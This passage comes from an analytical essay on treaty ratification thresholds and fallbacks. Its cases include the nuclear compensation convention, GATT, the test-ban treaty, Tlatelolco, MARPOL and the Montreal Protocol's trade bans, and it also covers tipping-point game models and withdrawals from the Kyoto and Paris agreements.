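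The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (1997) creates an international fund for victims of nuclear accidents. It could enter into force only once five states with a combined 400,000 units of installed nuclear capacity had joined, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Enters into Force* (2015). A unit is one megawatt of thermal power, the heat a reactor produces. Capacity is measured by the maximum power that each country's authorities allow, as the UK Government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) shows. Capacity largely determines what each member pays, so the threshold ensures that the fund has enough contributors of a reasonable size.

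Nineteen states had signed by early 2015, but only Argentina, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had ratified, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan joins nuclear damage convention* (2015). Those five had about 300,000 units of nuclear capacity, nearly all of it American. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put Japan's capacity at about 140,000 units, enough to pass the threshold. The convention entered into force on 15 April 2015, three months after Japan joined. Few other countries had enough reactors to fill the gap alone.

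Japan had kept all its reactors shut since 2013, after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but they still counted towards the total because their licences remained valid. Counting authorised power keeps the total steady when reactors close for repairs. It also makes the total depend on decisions by each government's own regulator, although a regulator would have little reason to overstate capacity, because that would raise the country's contribution.

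### Trade that outsiders share for free

The Information Technology Agreement of December 1996 removed tariffs on computers, chips and similar goods. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules required the participants to give the same tariff-free treatment to every WTO member, including those that kept their own tariffs. The participants would go ahead only if those representing "approximately 90 per cent of world trade" in the products had accepted by 1 April 1997, according to the clause quoted in an APEC workshop paper. This high threshold was a way to limit free riding, because most of the benefit of the cuts would go to countries that were making cuts themselves.

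The first signatories already held "well over 80 per cent" of trade in information technology products, according to the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996), and had less than four months to reach the required share. On 26 March 1997 the participants agreed that they had met the condition (WTO, 1997). The 25 approved schedules of tariff cuts covered more than 92% of the trade, according to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997). There were later 82 participants with about 97% of the trade, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*.

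A threshold of 90% gives a veto to anyone with more than about a tenth of the trade. The United States, Japan and the European Communities could probably each have stopped the agreement, but all three had signed the declaration and wanted the cuts. The word "approximately" let the participants judge for themselves whether they had enough trade. This prevented a dispute like the one over ballast water, because no small trader could make the others wait over a fraction of a percentage point. Such vagueness was reasonable in an agreement whose members all expected to gain from starting, but in a treaty between rivals a government could use it to deny that it was bound.

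### A tax convention with an American veto

In October 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a convention that would let countries tax part of the profits of very large companies that sell there, even if they are based elsewhere. In return, governments would remove their special taxes on digital services (OECD, *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges*, 2023). The convention would initially apply to groups with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10% of revenue. At least 30 jurisdictions would have to ratify it for it to take effect (ICAEW, *Multilateral convention brings pillar one another step closer to implementation*, 2023).

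For the OECD's Pillar One Amount A convention to enter into force, the states that ratify it would also need to hold 600 of about 1,000 points. Each state gets points according to the share of the affected companies whose ultimate parent is resident there. OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention* reports that the United States has 486. That leaves about 514 for all the other states together, so the convention cannot enter into force without the United States. No other country has the more than 400 points needed to block it alone.

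The drafters almost certainly knew they were giving the United States a veto, since they listed the points in an annex. A tax convention without the United States would have left out the home country of nearly half the affected companies. Lowering the threshold to 500 points would have removed the American veto, but if the United States had refused to join, the remaining states would have had only 14 points to spare, and any state with more than 14 could have blocked the convention.

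President Trump ended American participation by memorandum on 20 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US implementation of OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention*. A week earlier, the co-chairs of the negotiations had reported that governments still did not agree on the convention (EY, 2025). This disagreement was also an obstacle, but the clause would have let one government veto the convention even if all the others had agreed.

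### Fixed and moving baselines

The drafters fixed the OECD points in advance, like the emissions tables for Kyoto and Paris. The ballast water convention instead used each state's current share of the world fleet, so both the members' fleets and the world total could change while governments were deciding whether to join.

Suppose a treaty needs 35% of the world's tonnage to enter into force and its members hold 34%. If their fleets grow by 2% in a year while all the others grow by 5%, the members' share falls to 33.35%. A state with about 0.65% of the world's tonnage would have to join every year to keep the share level. Owners who dislike the treaty can also widen the gap by registering existing ships in non-member states. There is no evidence that owners did this on any scale with the ballast water treaty, but its clause would have allowed it.

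A fixed baseline removes this problem, but it goes out of date, as the Chinese figure in the Paris table did. The error can grow quickly in a fast-changing industry. Suppose one state has 10% of some capacity when governments adopt a treaty, and its holdings double every year while everyone else's grow by 20% a year. After three years it has 34% of the total. Under a fixed table with a two-thirds threshold, it would still count as 10% and the treaty could start without it, while a moving baseline would give it a veto.

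Drafters can choose something between a fixed table and continually updated figures. The Information Technology Agreement had a window so short that countries' shares could hardly change. The nuclear compensation convention required a fixed amount, 400,000 units, instead of a percentage, so growth outside the treaty could not push the threshold further away. But that amount would be half as large a share if the world had twice as many reactors. The depositary could also publish a new table each year and use it for the next twelve months. Governments would then know exactly which figures applied, and those figures would never be much more than a year out of date. This looks better than either extreme for a quantity that grows quickly. A fixed table is simpler if the quantity changes slowly or the drafters expect the ratifications within a year or two.

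### Four tests of a good measure

A good covered quantity tracks the harm, can be verified, is hard to relocate, and does not accidentally create a veto. None of the six instruments fully meets all four criteria.

| Measure | Tracks the harm | Possible to verify | Hard to relocate | Veto for a single state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet tonnage (ballast water) | partly | slowly | no | none |
| Fleet tonnage and recycling volume (Hong Kong) | fairly well | with effort | yards yes, ships no | none from tonnage |
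| Having a reactor that has gone critical (nuclear safety) | roughly | easily | yes | none |
| Authorised reactor power (nuclear compensation) | well | easily | yes | none |
| Trade in listed products (information technology) | well | approximately | mostly | the largest traders |
| Home countries of large companies (tax) | partly | easily | partly | United States |

Tonnage measures the volume inside a ship, but the damage from ballast water depends on how much water the ship carries and between which ports. A cruise ship, for example, has high tonnage but relatively little ballast. Discharged water would have been a better measure of the harm, but IMO would have needed records from every voyage, and it had trouble even checking a register of ships. Often nobody yet collects the data that best reflects the harm, so drafters may have to accept a cruder measure.

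The data need to be more precise when the total is close to the threshold. An approximate figure for Panama was enough, because its tonnage took the ballast water convention 18 percentage points past the threshold. Verification becomes difficult when many small states fill the last gap. Drafters can reduce this risk by not setting the threshold just above the share that willing states hold.

Relocation matters most when private owners can move what the treaty counts without asking a government. A shipowner can change a ship's flag with some paperwork, but nobody can move a reactor to another country. A data centre is about as hard to move as a power station, but a developer can rent one abroad quite quickly. A threshold based on where the machines are may therefore give weight to a government that has little control over the people using them. If the threshold instead counts computing power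 by the developer's home country, companies can change the count by setting up subsidiaries elsewhere.

Drafters can check for accidental vetoes by applying the veto rule before they adopt the text. They should then ask whether they would willingly give a veto to each state that would have one. If the clause contains a ratio, as the Hong Kong Convention's does, they also need to test different orders of joining, because the same 23 ratifications can meet the conditions in one order and fail to meet them in another.

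## What to do when a threshold is not met

A treaty can fall short of its ratification threshold even if its drafters tested the threshold carefully. The states that have ratified can then apply the treaty provisionally, let willing states waive the threshold for themselves, negotiate easier terms, or wait. Governments have tried all four, with quite different drawbacks.

### Applying the treaty provisionally

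Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the text allows it or if "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". That agreement doesn't have to be another treaty. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, also allows for a declaration by one state that the others accept. Provisions applied this way legally bind the states that take part.

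The longest-running case of an unmet threshold is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which cut tariffs and set rules for trade among its members. It was to enter into force once governments with 85% of the members' external trade had accepted it. A table of trade shares from the 1955 revision, in the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, gives the United States 20.6% and Britain 20.3%, so either could have blocked the agreement alone. Only two governments ever accepted it. Liberia did so in 1950 but withdrew in 1953, and Haiti, with 0.1% of the trade, accepted in 1952.

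The negotiators had expected a long wait, so in October 1947 they also wrote a short Protocol of Provisional Application. Eight governments, including the American, British and French, promised to apply the agreement from 1 January 1948 if all eight signed by 15 November. The protocol had its own minimum participation clause, but it named only governments that wanted the agreement and gave them sixteen days to sign.

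The terms of GATT's provisional application were also easier. According to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*, governments had to apply the tariff cuts in full, but most of the other trade rules only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", so they could start without asking their parliaments to change any laws. They could also leave on sixty days' notice. The drafters expected the exemption for existing laws to be brief, because the charter of a planned International Trade Organization would soon replace the rules. That organization was never created, and GATT operated provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995.

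The exemption was the main drawback. In 1949 the members agreed that it covered only laws that left a government no choice. Brazil could keep taxes that discriminated against imports, for example, because a 1945 law fixed them and only its Congress could change that law. Governments were still invoking the exemption four decades later. In 1989 a GATT panel rejected Norway's claim that it covered limits on imported apples and pears, and in 1992 another panel rejected Canada's claim that it covered rules on selling beer.

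Provisional application also removed the incentive to accept the agreement definitively. In 1955 the members decided that a government could accept definitively and keep its exemption, so acceptance would have changed very little at home, but no government accepted on those terms. The members discussed definitive application again in 1965, 1977 and 1990, with the same result. They already had the tariff cuts, and they could probably leave more easily than under a treaty in force.

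Provisional application can also cover a short delay before a treaty enters into force. The breakup of the Warsaw Pact delayed the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. Its signatories applied parts of it from July 1992, and it entered fully into force that November. In 2009 Russia was the only party to the European Convention on Human Rights that had not ratified Protocol No. 14, which would speed up the European Court's work and needed ratification by every party. The parties agreed that willing states could apply its main procedures at once. Under a clause quoted by the International Law Commission, this arrangement would end when the protocol entered into force. Russia ratified in February 2010, after receiving assurances about how the Court would work. In both cases nearly every state already wanted the treaty, and the obstacle was temporary.

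### Proposals for the test ban

The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it, and nine still have not. *Beyond Article XIV* (Johnson 2003) proposed applying the treaty provisionally in the meantime. Its draft agreement would apply everything except the entry-into-force article. States that had ratified would be included unless they opted out, and other signatories could opt in by notifying the depositary. A state could leave on the grounds listed in the treaty's withdrawal clause, and the arrangement would end once the treaty entered into force.

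Lawyers disagree about who would have to consent. Johnson thought any group of ratifiers could go ahead, because nothing stops them from doing what they agree to do among themselves. Carlson (2019) reads "negotiating States" in Article 25 as all the states that took part in adopting the text. On that reading, states could consent through another UN General Assembly resolution, like the one that adopted the treaty. But India voted against that resolution, and it is doubtful that outvoting India again would count as getting its agreement. Some governments might also need new approval at home, because their parliaments consented to a ban that would bind them only after all 44 had joined.

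The political objections are that the step would admit defeat on entry into force, annoy the United States, which helps pay for the monitoring network, and relieve the pressure on India, Pakistan and North Korea to join. Johnson replied that American opposition had already relieved that pressure. Later events support her on this point. In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the General Assembly's resolution on the treaty, according to VCDNP (2026), so years of caution have not kept its support.

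Carlson raised a more serious problem. All the ratifiers would have to agree, because the treaty would split into two regimes if only some took part, and Carlson thought such agreement unlikely. The benefits would also be limited, because the United States, China and Russia could stay out and refuse inspectors. The same would have been true under an easier entry-into-force clause.

### Letting willing states waive the condition

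The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its conditions for entry into force were very demanding. Every state in the region had to ratify, outside powers with territory there had to accept the ban for that territory, the nuclear powers had to promise to respect the zone, and the members had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA. But Article 28 let any state waive these conditions, wholly or in part, in a declaration attached to its ratification. If a state waived them all, the treaty took effect for it immediately.

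When Barbados ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in April 1969, eleven states had ratified and waived its entry-into-force conditions, which was enough to set up the treaty's own agency. The treaty was in operation little more than two years after it opened for signature. The table of parties in *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, an encyclopaedia article, shows that other states ratified without a full waiver. Brazil did so in January 1968, and the treaty did not take effect for it until May 1994. Chile ratified in 1974 and had no obligations under the treaty until 1994 either. Argentina signed in 1967 but did not ratify until 1994.

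Argentina and Brazil were rivals with the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, so for a quarter of a century the zone left out the two countries that mattered most to it. Brazil could also cite its ratification while remaining free of the ban. A smaller gap was in the area the zone covered. Under Article 4 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (IAEA), the zone covers only the territory of states for which the treaty is in force until the original conditions are met, when it expands to a much larger area that includes open ocean.

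Without the waiver, though, the treaty would have bound nobody for 35 years. All 33 states have now ratified it, according to NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*, but Cuba, the last, did so only in 2002. Most of the early members had no plans for nuclear weapons and lost little by going first. Brazil, which cared what its rival did, could keep the original conditions. With individual waivers, each state is therefore bound only on terms it chose.

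The test-ban treaty has no such clause, but Carlson suggests that its ratifiers could achieve something similar together. By protocol or resolution, they could waive their own right not to be bound until all 44 had joined, which would impose nothing on anyone else. Carlson also describes a shorter route, which he credits to Koplow's *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* (2017), in which the parties make a brief agreement declaring that the treaty is in force among them. If every ratifier then acted as though it were, Carlson argues, any doubt about its legality would fade. But a single objector could prevent this, because the treaty would take effect for all of them. Russia's consent is no longer needed, since it withdrew its ratification in 2023, but the result would be worth less because Britain and France are now the only nuclear-armed ratifiers.

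### Renegotiating

Governments can also change what the treaty requires of its members. In 1973 they adopted MARPOL, a convention against pollution from ships. To enter into force, it needed ratification by 15 states that together had half the world's merchant tonnage. By 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified, with less than 1% of the tonnage between them. States had to accept the rules on oil and liquid chemicals together, and many governments were not ready for the rules on chemicals.

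After a series of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976–77, governments resumed negotiations. In 1978 they wrote a protocol that absorbed the convention, which was not yet in force, so that a state joining the protocol accepted both. The protocol put off the chemical rules until at least three years after entry into force and made some of the tanker rules stricter. The threshold stayed at 15 states and 50% of tonnage. The combined treaty entered into force in October 1983, and the chemical rules followed in April 1987. The negotiators had made the treaty easier to join by delaying one part of it for several years, rather than by lowering the threshold.

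The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) had the opposite problem, because it was about to meet its threshold without the countries that mattered most to Part XI, its rules on deep seabed mining. It required sixty ratifications, from any states. The sixtieth arrived in November 1993, so the convention would enter into force a year later. Almost all sixty came from developing countries. The industrialised states objected to Part XI, and they were home to most of the companies able to do the mining.

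In July 1994, less than four months before the convention was due to start, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI. It dropped compulsory transfers of mining technology and limits on production, both of which the United States had opposed. Its entry-into-force clause avoided the earlier mistake by requiring forty states, including at least seven of those that a 1982 resolution had identified as early investors in seabed mining. At least five of the seven had to be developed countries. The resolution covered more than seven states, so no single investor state could block entry into force.

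The agreement also applied provisionally from the day the convention took effect, and governments that had supported its adoption took part unless they opted out. Provisional application was to end in November 1998 if the investor condition was still unmet. The Netherlands became the fifth developed investor to ratify in June 1996, and the agreement entered into force a month later. Johnson presents this as a case of provisional application convincing mining companies that they could not overturn the seabed rules. The agreement's text suggests otherwise, since it gave the companies' governments most of the changes they had asked for. These concessions won over most of the industrialised states. The United States, which had the strongest objections, still has not ratified, and its provisional membership of the seabed authority ended in 1998.

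Carlson mentions the 1994 agreement as a possible precedent for the test ban, because governments substantially changed the convention before it entered into force. But the countries that gave something up in 1994 did so to gain members with money and technology. India originally objected that the test-ban treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and the nuclear-armed states have shown no sign of offering one.

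### Waiting

Waiting does the least harm when states already behave as the treaty requires. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new emission caps for 2013 to 2020. Three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192, had to accept it. They reached that number in October 2020, and the amendment took effect after the usual ninety days, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

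The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol gave caps to only 37 states and the European Union. Even if all 38 had accepted it promptly, it would have needed at least 106 more acceptances from parties without caps, whose governments had no reason to resist it or to hurry. The EU and most of the others with caps had already made their cuts under their own laws, and the parties had agreed that any of them could apply the amendment provisionally. The delay therefore probably made little difference to emissions, but for eight years a government could have abandoned its cap without breaking a treaty in force. A restriction that states would drop unless it bound their rivals would not have survived the same delay.

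This failure was easy to avoid with a threshold that counted only parties with new caps, or a share of their emissions. Entry into force would then have depended on the governments the amendment regulated.

### Fallbacks that a drafter can write in

All these remedies required a new agreement at a bad time, except the Tlatelolco waiver, which was in the treaty from the start. Drafters can write other remedies into the original text too.

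A deadline is the simplest remedy, but the text has to specify what happens when it passes. The treaty can lapse, which frees early ratifiers from waiting indefinitely and makes the result of refusing clear to holdouts. Alternatively, the deadline can trigger a decision by the governments that are ready to proceed. Under international cocoa agreements, if exporters and importers have not met the thresholds by a set date, the UN Secretary-General convenes those governments, and they can put the agreement into force among themselves, provisionally or definitively, in whole or in part. This has kept cocoa agreements running, although most never met their original conditions.

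A treaty can also lower its threshold over time. In the example of ten identical states, each state gains 6.5 a year if all ten join, and a lone outsider gains 9. Suppose the clause requires all ten at first and nine after a delay. A state that holds out loses 6.5 for each year of delay and then gains an extra 2.5 a year. If the treaty would be useful for twenty years and the state values every year equally, it benefits from holding out only if the delay is shorter than about five and a half years. If the treaty would be useful for five years, the break-even delay is about seventeen months. To deter holding out, the delay must last at least about 28% of the treaty's useful life, and if a state holds out anyway, the other nine gain nothing during the delay.

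A shorter delay is enough if the likely absences are accidental. If each of the ten states has a 95% chance of ratifying, as in the earlier example, lowering the threshold from ten to nine after the delay raises the treaty's chance of starting from 60% to 91%, and the treaty still starts without delay if all ten ratify. The threshold should not fall below the smallest group that would rather have the treaty than not. In the example where outsiders gain an advantage over members, that group was eight states, and a treaty that started with seven would harm its members.

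Drafters who cannot foresee the obstacle may prefer to give a conference the power to lower the threshold. Some delegations to the test ban negotiations proposed such a "waiver conference", but dropped the idea when others opposed it. Johnson reports that Canada, Austria and others later secured the treaty's present conferences on the explicit understanding that these could not waive the list of 44 states that must ratify. Carlson thinks a waiver might just fit the conferences' mandate "to accelerate the ratification process", whereas Johnson reads the negotiating record as ruling it out. Since the ratifiers cannot yet amend the treaty either, nobody has clear power to change the list until all 44 states have ratified.

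A conference with the power to lower the threshold would need rules on who votes. Israel, which had signed the test-ban treaty but not ratified it, kept a direct mention of the Non-Proliferation Treaty out of the 2003 conference's final declaration. Johnson criticised the ratifiers for giving away one of the few privileges they could offer. If states outside the treaty can block a lower threshold, the conference has no power over them. Only ratifiers should therefore vote, and they should decide by a large majority instead of by consensus. A government that ratified because the clause required its rival's participation also needs protection from the majority. The treaty can let it withdraw its ratification within a few months of the vote, before the treaty enters into force.

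### What an exit does to the pressure to ratify

Any fallback gives a reluctant state reason to think that the others will go ahead without it. This is the credibility problem again, but now a holdout doesn't have to guess whether nine governments would rewrite a clause, because the treaty sets out the fallback procedure.

The effect of starting a treaty without a holdout depends on what the holdout loses when the treaty starts. For Carlson, a key question about the test ban is whether starting without certain states would increase or reduce the pressure on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention reached its threshold without the United States, and the prospect of being left outside when it started helped push the Senate to vote. GATT gave its members all the trade benefits without definitive acceptance, and they never accepted it definitively. Letting a treaty start without meeting its threshold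 is therefore safer if the treaty gives members something it withholds from outsiders, such as trade, technology or votes. Provisional application should also have a fixed end date, as it did in the seabed agreement, so that it does not become a permanent substitute for ratification.

Leaving out a fallback keeps pressure on the required states only if they would regret the treaty's failure. Johnson thinks the test ban's rigid list of required states increased India's hostility and took pressure off its pro-nuclear politicians. A clause without a fallback adds no pressure on a state like that, and it leaves the willing states without a treaty in force. But in a treaty between rivals, where each would refuse to act without the others, an automatic fallback could bind states to a restraint they accepted only if everyone joined. An individual waiver is safer there because it applies only to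 governments that choose it.

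## After the treaty starts: outsiders and withdrawals

A threshold influences states while they are deciding whether to start a treaty. Once the treaty is in force, the threshold does little to bring in the remaining states or stop members from leaving. Drafters need other provisions for both problems, and these can change which threshold makes sense.

### Refusing to trade with outsiders

Members of the Montreal Protocol must not trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with states outside it. UNEP's original 1987 text of *Article 4* gave each party one year from the protocol's entry into force to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties. The parties also had three years to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and any party that accepted the list would then stop importing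 those products from non-parties.

UNEP's current text of *Article 4* applies the export ban to every party and to chemicals that governments added later. Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making the chemicals, and must not offer new subsidies or credit for those exports.

Under the article, the parties may let a state that has not joined keep trading if it gives them data showing that it fully complies with the controls. A state that has joined the protocol but has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so governments come under the same pressure each time the parties add a substance.

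The bans are easiest to enforce when customs officers can recognize banned goods by looking at them. The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible.

Without the bans, an outsider would have benefited from the recovering ozone layer while still using cheap chemicals and selling them to anyone who wanted them. Under the bans, it loses more suppliers and customers with each state that joins.

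### The tipping point

The example of ten identical states shows how this changes a government's choice. Each state gives up 3.5 by showing restraint and gains 1 from each state that does so. Suppose that members stop trading certain goods with outsiders, and that each broken trading link lowers both countries' payoffs by 1. The table shows what a state gets by joining or staying out, assuming the other members stay in either way.

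| Other states that have joined | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, with trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 0 |

Without a ban, a state is always better off staying out. A ban makes joining the better choice, but only once six other states have joined. Economists call this threshold a tipping point.

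The threshold for this treaty should therefore be seven. Each of the seven founders would have six partners and gain 0.5. The other three states would then do better by joining, and once all ten were members, each would gain 6.5. The states' threat not to start without a seventh member is also believable, because six states that went ahead would lose 1.5 each. With a lower threshold, the treaty could start with members who would rather leave. A higher threshold would add delay without bringing in more states.

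Such a treaty still needs a threshold, because a government that expects only three or four others to join would otherwise stay out.

The tipping point depends on how much states lose when trade is cut. If a state loses only 0.5 from each broken trade link, joining is clearly better only after eight others have joined, so the threshold should be nine. If it loses 0.2 per link, a state does better as the only outsider (7.2) than as the tenth member (6.5), so the ban can't keep all ten states in the treaty. Drafters won't know these figures precisely. They should probably set the threshold a little above their best estimate, because waiting for an extra member only delays the treaty, while starting one member short may cause it to unravel.

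### Whether people choose the tipping rules

Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether groups would choose such rules for themselves. They put 300 students in Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student started each round with 5 tokens and decided whether to contribute, which cost all 5.

In the voluntary game, each contribution gave each of the five students 2 tokens. If everyone contributed, each student ended the round with 10 tokens, and if nobody did, each kept 5. But a student who held back while the other four contributed got 13, so self-interest led everyone to hold back.

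In the tipping game, students who did not contribute got nothing from the contributions of others. Suppose a contribution costs *c*, the tipping rules add a further cost *d*, and each contribution is worth *b* to contributors and *α* to everyone else. A player then does better by contributing if more than (*c* + *d* − *b*)/(*b* − *α*) others do so. In the experiment, *c* was 5, *b* was 2 and *α* was 0. When *d* was 0, a student did better by contributing if at least two others did. Raising *d* to 2 increased that number to three and meant that full contribution brought each student only 8 tokens. The extra cost *d* represents the inefficiency of rules such as a required technology, which may cost more than a simple limit on pollution.

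In the main part of the experiment, each group voted four times on which game to play, and everyone could see the votes. After each vote, the group played the winning game for five rounds.

| Result | Tipping rules at no extra cost | Tipping rules costing 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose tipping in the first vote | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Groups that chose tipping in the last vote | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
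| Contributions in the last phase, tipping game | 100% | 94% |
| Contributions in the last phase, voluntary game | no group chose it | 10% |
| Average tokens per round in the last phase, tipping game | 10 | 7.5 |
| Average tokens per round in the last phase, voluntary game | no group chose it | 5.5 |

Every group adopted the tipping rules by the second vote when they cost nothing extra. When the rules did cost extra, ten groups never tried them, although contributions in the voluntary game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. Groups that had co-operated fairly well in the voluntary game were the least likely to switch, so their early success left them worse off. Of the students in groups that never switched, 82% would have advised a new group not to switch either.

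Another twenty groups had to play both games before they could vote, and thirteen of them chose the tipping game in the last vote. The five groups that failed to co-ordinate when they first played it, without a vote to show them what the others intended, never chose it afterwards. A bad start can therefore discourage people from choosing rules that would have worked, which is another reason not to let a treaty begin below its tipping point.

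Barrett and Dannenberg compare the reluctant groups with the governments that tried to reduce oil pollution from ships. For more than fifty years, they tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers discharged, which was cheaper in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s, governments turned to the MARPOL convention, which set a standard for how tankers were built. Ports could enforce the standard by turning away ships that did not comply.

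The experiment is good evidence that people undervalue rules that look costly, but weaker evidence about trade bans. In the experiment, software applied the penalty automatically, and non-contributors got nothing from the public good. By contrast, a government outside an ozone treaty still benefits from a healthier ozone layer, and the members have to enforce the ban themselves at some cost to their own companies.

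### How much the ozone bans mattered

Almost every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and Barrett and Dannenberg regard it as a treaty that tipped. Once enough countries limited their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, exporters wanted to make substitutes, and once enough exporters made substitutes, importers were willing to give up the chemicals. But Barrett and Dannenberg add that nobody can know what would have happened under different rules.

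It is hard to separate the effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans from that of its other incentives to join. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a study of how governments might jointly manage efforts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, credits both the trade restrictions and the fund that paid for developing countries to switch to other chemicals with creating strong incentives to join. It does not measure the effect of either.

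The dates suggest that the bans were not the only reason countries joined. The large consumer countries that brought the protocol into force ratified in 1988, before any ban applied, and had other reasons to do so. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed in 1990 to set up the fund. Both had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves, so they could stay out for longer than a small country that exported refrigerators. The bans probably mattered most to such small exporters, and made the fund's offer more attractive to the rest.

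### Objections to using trade

A ban on imports from countries outside a treaty departs from the WTO rule that members must generally treat one another's goods alike. The rule has exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. No government has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's bans, so no panel has decided whether the exceptions cover them. Letting outsiders trade if they comply with the controls probably makes a ban easier to defend, because it then depends on what a country does and not only on whether it has joined.

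Trade bans also hurt the members' own trade. In the ten-state example with seven members, each member gains 3.5 from the treaty but loses 3 in trade with the three outsiders. One version of the climate model in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) assumes that coalition members bear half the cost of the sanctions they impose. Members that expect such losses may prefer not to enforce the ban, which is one reason strong restrictions can lack credibility. Montreal's members had an easier task because the banned goods were a small part of their trade and some of their largest chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes.

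Linking trade to the supply of a public good can put existing co-operation at risk if the trade is valuable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that such a link creates, at best, a game in which players may or may not co-ordinate on the better outcome. In their experiment, whether the link helped or hurt depended on how much the players could gain from trade.

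Outsiders can also retaliate. The Trump administration has warned of tariffs on countries that support carbon taxes on shipping, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). A trade ban works best on a country that needs the members' markets more than they need its market. Two or three states hold much of what an AI restriction treaty would limit, and if one of them stays out, a ban may hurt the members more than it hurts that state.

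### When members leave

A trade ban also discourages withdrawal, because a state that leaves becomes an outsider and loses the trade. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement had anything similar.

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, both treaties stay in force even if withdrawals take them below their entry-into-force thresholds. The article mentions only the number of parties, not shares of emissions or named states, but there's no obvious reason to treat those thresholds differently.

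Canada was the first country to leave the Kyoto Protocol. It notified the UN on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later (United Nations, *Canada*, 2011). Its environment minister argued that the protocol would not work because it did not commit the United States or China to any cuts (IISD, 2011). He also put the cost of meeting Canada's target at $13.6 billion (Physics Today, *Canada to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol*, 2011). His government had said since 2006 that it would not implement the protocol.

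Kyoto's entry-into-force threshold would not have helped Canada even if it had continued to apply after the treaty started. The industrialised states that had joined still accounted for well over 55% of the emissions counted, and for about 60% after Canada left. Canada was complaining about two countries whose participation the threshold did not require.

Canada's withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the end of the period its cap covered. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but keeps any obligations that carrying it out has already created. UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol and its effects* (2014) examined whether Canada still had to report on how it had met its duties before it left, and found the answer unclear. Canada kept reporting its emissions under the UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent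 treaty, but left out the extra information that Kyoto required.

Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by listing the duties that survive withdrawal. Under a 1991 convention on assessing cross-border environmental damage, a state that leaves must still follow the procedure for any project it has already notified to its neighbours. A treaty that caps an activity could similarly require a departing state to submit its final accounts and accept inspection covering its time as a member.

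The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and it rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. It gave notice again on 27 January 2025 and left exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). The second exit was quicker because the agreement's three-year bar on giving notice had already run out.

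The United States is now also leaving the UN climate convention. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. In mid-November 2026 the United States was still outside the Paris Agreement, although members of Congress were pressing for its return at the UN climate conference in Türkiye, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). After February 2027 a future president will find it harder to rejoin Paris, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement.

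No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports that even Argentina, whose president is close to Trump, has stayed. The only other states outside are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to The Independent's *US officially withdraws from Paris Agreement setting 'disturbing precedent'* (2026). The remaining members account for about 80% of the emissions in the agreement's official table. But staying requires little of them, and a treaty with strict limits might not have kept them so easily.

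### Notice periods between rivals

In a treaty between rivals, one departure may lead to others, and a notice period gives the remaining members time to respond. Suppose every member must give six months' notice, and a rival takes one month to decide that it will leave too. The rival then stays bound for one month after the first state is free. A longer notice period doesn't shorten that month, but it gives the rival more time to prepare and diplomats more time to change the first state's mind. But the departing state can also use the notice period to prepare, and it may have started before giving notice.

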